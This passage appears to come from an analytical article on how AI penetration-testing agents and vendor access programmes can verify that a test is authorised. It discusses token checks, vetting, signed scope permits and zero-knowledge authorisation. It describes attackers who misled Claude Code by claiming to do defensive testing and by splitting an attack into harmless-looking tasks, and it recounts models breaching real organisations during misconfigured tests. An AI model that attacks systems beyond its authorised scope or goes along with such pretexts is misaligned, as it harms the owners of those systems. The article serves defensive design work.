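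Honest testing firms want this, because filters that interrupt an approved test are a nuisance. But if the filters don't interrupt an ordinary attack, they also won't interrupt one that the target's owner never agreed to. The four successes under Defense Access also show that the lower tier, which individuals can join, does not completely block multistage attacks.

Some limits remain after approval. Help Net Security reports that at the Red Team tier Anthropic still blocks actions that could cause physical harm or widespread disruption, such as deploying ransomware. Ten challenges may not have included any of these actions. Anthropic also normally requires customers to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, and it can withdraw access. This monitoring might catch a tester who behaves like a criminal, but it is less likely to catch one who runs a careful, professional test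 of the wrong company's server.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak, which has two levels. In Daybreak Blue, several of OpenAI's general models refuse less often when a customer does defensive work, such as analysing malware or checking that a patch works. Daybreak Red adds models specialised for cybersecurity and covers penetration testing and exploit development.

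Individuals can normally apply only for Blue, and they must verify their identity and protect their account with a physical security key. Organisations may have to describe their security capabilities and the work they want to do, and Red requires a separate approval with stronger verification. OpenAI also considers the risks, the intended use and whether the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. As an individual, a freelance penetration tester may not qualify for Red even with a signed contract for every job.

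OpenAI restricts Daybreak to systems that the customer owns, operates or has explicit authorisation to test. The word "operates" weakens this rule because it also covers web agencies and hosting companies. The same instructions also include a stricter rule that customers need explicit authorisation to test any system they don't own. The stricter rule is better because operating a system is much closer to controlling it than to having a mandate to test it.

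OpenAI's policy on cyber abuse also forbids malicious or unauthorised activity, including work "in excess of granted authorization". That would cover a tester who was hired to attack a marketing site and also targets the billing system. The customer has to follow this rule, but OpenAI's overview of Daybreak describes no step where anyone checks the target.

Clients of large security firms can benefit from these models without joining Daybreak. According to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), approved partners use the models in their work for clients, who never get direct access. OpenAI writes that the safeguards "can include" identity verification and defined testing scopes, depending on the work. Help Net Security's *Your security vendor gets the frontier cyber model, you get the findings* points out that no fixed set of safeguards applies to every job,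 so a client's protection depends on its contract. Clients can at least negotiate their contracts, but the owner of a system the firm tests by mistake has no contract to rely on.

### Vetted firms and verified targets

The two kinds of check catch different people. The table describes both as if they work as intended, but a researcher has found and reported flaws in AWS's verification.

| Requester | Vetting by an AI company | Proof-of-control check |
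|---|---|---|
| Stranger without a vetted account | Stopped | Stopped |
| Intruder with a foothold but no vetted account | Stopped | Passes |
| Employee of a vetted firm who adds a system the client never approved | Passes | Usually stopped, since they can't place the token |
| In-house tester at a vetted company who has no mandate for this system | Passes | Passes if they or a helpful colleague can place the token |
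| Intruder who hires a vetted firm while posing as the owner | Passes, because the firm is the one vetted | Passes, because the intruder places the token |

Combining the checks works well in the second and third rows. An intruder who controls a marketing site can place a token but would struggle to pass as an accredited testing firm. A careless employee at such a firm has the accreditation but can't edit the DNS of a company that never hired the firm.

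The last two rows are harder. Suppose the intruder on the marketing site writes to a vetted firm, claims to be the company's head of IT and orders a test of the whole domain. The firm is genuine, so the AI company was right to approve it. The firm asks for a token, and the intruder places it within minutes. Both checks worked as designed, but nobody entitled to approve the test knows about it. The firm could prevent this by confirming the order with the company over an independent channel, and the AI company could make this a condition of access.

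The invented figures from earlier illustrate the drawback of requiring both checks. After the token check, 8,820 mandated requesters, 196 unmandated insiders and 47.5 intruders remain. Suppose that 60% of the mandated requesters and 60% of the insiders work for an organisation that an AI company has vetted, and that 2% of the intruders have obtained a vetted account.

| | Passed the token check | Also vetted |
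|---|---|---|
| Mandated requesters | 8,820 | 5,292 |
| Unmandated insiders | 196 | 117.6 |
| Intruders | 47.5 | 0.95 |

The odds that a request comes from a mandated requester rather than an intruder rise from 186:1 to about 5,570:1. The odds against unmandated insiders stay at 45:1, because vetting an employer doesn't show which employees have permission. The service also turns away 3,528 honest customers, or about 76 for each intruder it stops, compared with about 21 delayed by confirmation with a known contact in the earlier example.

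Many of those 3,528 would be small firms and sole traders that have never had a reason to get vetted. A service could reduce the effect by letting customers choose between vetting and confirmation by a known contact, but an intruder would then choose whichever check they could pass.

### When the agent has only a story to judge

A person can also ask a general-purpose agent to run a test without going through a testing service or an access programme. The agent then has little to judge by except what the requester tells it.

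In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic called the group GTG-1002 and believed that the Chinese state sponsored it. The operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms and told Claude that it was doing defensive testing. They also split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless.

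A proof-of-control check would have helped at the start, because the operators had no access to their targets yet and couldn't have placed a token. Once inside an organisation, they might have been able to place one, depending on what they had reached. Vetting would have tested their story more directly by requiring a real firm's papers or its account. A group with a state's resources might get either, but that is much harder than claiming to work in security.

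Splitting up the tasks causes a separate problem. An agent asked only to list the services on one machine may not know that the machine belongs to a target, or that other sessions are attacking the rest of the network. Even an agent that is excellent at judging permission can't assess a test it doesn't know about, so any evidence of permission has to accompany every task.

Models sometimes object without being told to. In 2026, Claude models breached real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, and Anthropic's assessment found that the models tried to stop the task in some cases. They presumably carried on in others, so the incidents are evidence that a model can notice a problem, but a weak basis for relying on it to do so. Anthropic also noted that these tests lacked the filters it ships with its products.

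The comparison on CyScenarioBench doesn't show how much weight a model gives to evidence of permission, because it varied the customer's tier. A more direct experiment would give a model the same job several times and change only the grounds for permission: no claim, a bare claim, a token that the requester has just placed, or an approval that the owner has confirmed. It would need both genuine and false requests, since a model that refuses everything would look very safe if tested only on false ones.

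The most informative comparison would be between the token and the confirmed approval. If a model went ahead equally often in both cases, it would be treating control of a system as permission to test it. If it treated a token no differently from a bare claim, it would be ignoring good evidence that the requester isn't a stranger.

### Permissions that software can enforce

Once someone has decided what an agent may attack, a signed scope token can limit the agent to those targets. Unlike the token in a proof-of-control check, this one works like a permit that the agent's software reads before each action.

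dos Santos (2026), in *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses*, describes such a permit for NeuroSploit, an open-source testing tool. The permit belongs to the harness, which is the software around an AI model that gives it tools and limits what it can do. It lists the client, the operator, the systems in scope, the most drastic action allowed and the dates between which it is valid. In simplified form, the rule is:

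allow the action = the signature is valid AND the permit is in date AND nobody has replayed it AND it was issued for this harness AND the target and the action fall within both the permit and the local settings

The agent's own reasoning can narrow the scope but can't widen it. If a page on the marketing site states that the billing system is also in scope, the harness should block any attack on it, even if the agent believes the page. This is an improvement over writing the scope into the agent's instructions, which the agent may misread or come to ignore.

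dos Santos ran six tests of the permit. The harness accepted a valid permit, refused one that had been altered and one signed with the wrong key, and flagged one that had expired. It also dropped a host outside the permit from the list of systems to test. But when the main target itself was outside the permit, the harness went ahead with reconnaissance and logged the start of the job as allowed. In dos Santos (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses*, the same design appears with the statement that every action is checked against the permit before execution. The failed test shows why such a statement needs testing. Since dos Santos wrote both the tool and the tests, and more difficult tests (such as redirects to outside systems) remain to be done, these results are an early check of one design.

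NeuroSploit currently signs permits with a shared secret, so anyone who can verify a permit can also write one. Dos Santos acknowledges that the signature proves that someone held the key, "not client intent". Under the proposed remedy, the client would sign with a private key and the harness would check the signature with the matching public key, so the operator could no longer write a permit in the client's name.

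This still does not specify how the harness learns which public key belongs to the client. An intruder who poses as the client and e-mails their own key can then sign valid permits.

Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, propose something more ambitious. They argue that proof of who an agent is, or that someone has delegated power to it, doesn't establish that a particular request is allowed. They want a separate proof for each request, which would show four things:

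1. The request comes from this agent.
2. It concerns this action on this system.
3. It applies in the present circumstances.
4. It satisfies a stated version of the policy.

Suppose a company's policy lets its head of security order tests of billing.example.com in December. An agent acting for the head of security could give the testing service a zero-knowledge proof that a test on 10 December satisfies the policy. Such a proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the private facts behind it, so the service would not necessarily learn the person's name or the rest of their powers.

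The prototype covers only part of this and leaves the third element for later work. Also, a proof that the agent may test the billing system doesn't show that it then tests only the billing system. The researchers treat this as a central open problem. They relate it to the "confused deputy", a long-known weakness in which a program with legitimate powers is tricked into using them for someone who lacks them. A testing agent that works for an intruder is a good example.

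Both designs enforce a permission faithfully, even if there was a mistake about who gave it. The four elements of the proof alone don't require the company to have vouched for the head of security's role. A policy could require a signed credential for that role, but the service would still have to trust whoever signed it.

If a service gives the intruder on the marketing site a permit for the whole domain, the harness stays within that domain but attacks the billing system, because the permit includes it. The signature is valid and the log is complete, even though the owner never agreed to any of the testing.

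Permits make such a mistake easier to contain. Dos Santos recommends short-lived permits and a list of cancelled ones, organised by engagement and issuer. If a service discovers that an account belongs to an intruder, it could cancel every permit that account obtained, including those for tests already running.

### What the agent can do after a passed check

An agent that has just found its token on example.com can do more than accept or refuse the whole request. The table continues the invented example, in which 8,820 requesters with a mandate pass the token check.

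| Option | What can still go wrong | Cost to the mandated requesters |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed with the full test | Intruders and unmandated insiders get everything they asked for | None |
| Narrow the scope to the host with the token | They still get a test of that host | About 2,205 must place more tokens or accept a smaller test |
| Ask for a mandate | A confident liar passes | A few minutes each, and about 265 must find out who approved the test |
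| Send the findings to a known contact | The test can still cause damage | About 882 wait for their report |
| Stop on signs of a break-in | Careful intruders and most insiders are unaffected | About 441 have their test paused |

An agent can reasonably proceed with something like a light scan of the marketing site's public pages, but proceeding becomes much harder to justify once the agent starts exploiting what it finds.

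The figure for narrowing again assumes that a quarter of requests from people with a mandate go beyond the host with the token. Narrowing does not stop a web administrator without a mandate who only wants a test of the marketing site.

Asking for a mandate is the least burdensome option that deals with such an administrator. The agent could ask who approved the test and when, and who owns each system. Suppose these questions stop 60% of the 80 insiders who want to prove a point, because they admit that nobody approved the test. Suppose they also stop 10% of the 80 who wrongly believe they have a mandate, 30% of the 20 former employees and none of the 16 acting in bad faith. That makes 62 insiders. If 3% of mandated requesters can't answer straight away, the questions hold up about 265 of them, or roughly four for each insider stopped. The phone call to a manager held up about eight for each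 insider it stopped, but it stopped 161 insiders.

Intruders will usually have an answer ready, and an agent in a chat can't tell a real name from an invented one. It is therefore worth asking everyone, but an answer, or even an authorisation letter, is weak evidence until someone at the company confirms it.

Sending the findings to a known contact lets the test go ahead without giving an intruder what they most want. If the contact fails to respond for 10% of requesters who have a mandate, as in the earlier example, those customers get their test on time but not their report. This can matter a great deal if the agent has found a serious flaw that criminals might already be using. The service could reduce the risk by telling the contact at once that an urgent finding is waiting.

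The agent would also have to keep the findings out of the chat, because reporting each success along the way would give the requester most of the report. Even then, an intruder who controls the marketing site's server can watch the attacks arrive there and see which ones work. They couldn't watch attacks on the billing system in the same way, so withholding the report protects the billing system better than the marketing site.

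In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Anthropic makes a related argument for products that give users only a specific result, such as a patch, and no direct access to the model, because a malicious user then can't steer the model towards an exploit. This is sensible for someone repairing their own code. But in a penetration test of a live system, the result itself is dangerous, because an intruder can learn where to look even from a list of suggested fixes.

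Of these options, only stopping on signs of a break-in responds to what the agent sees during the test. Stopping is most disruptive for a company that already knows about the break-in and ordered the test to find out how it happened. That company should be able to resume the test quickly if a known contact confirms the order.

An agent can on its own narrow the scope, ask a question or stop. It can reach the owner only if the company that runs it supplies an independent contact and a way to deliver the report. Otherwise, an agent that doubts the requester can only accept the risk or turn them away.
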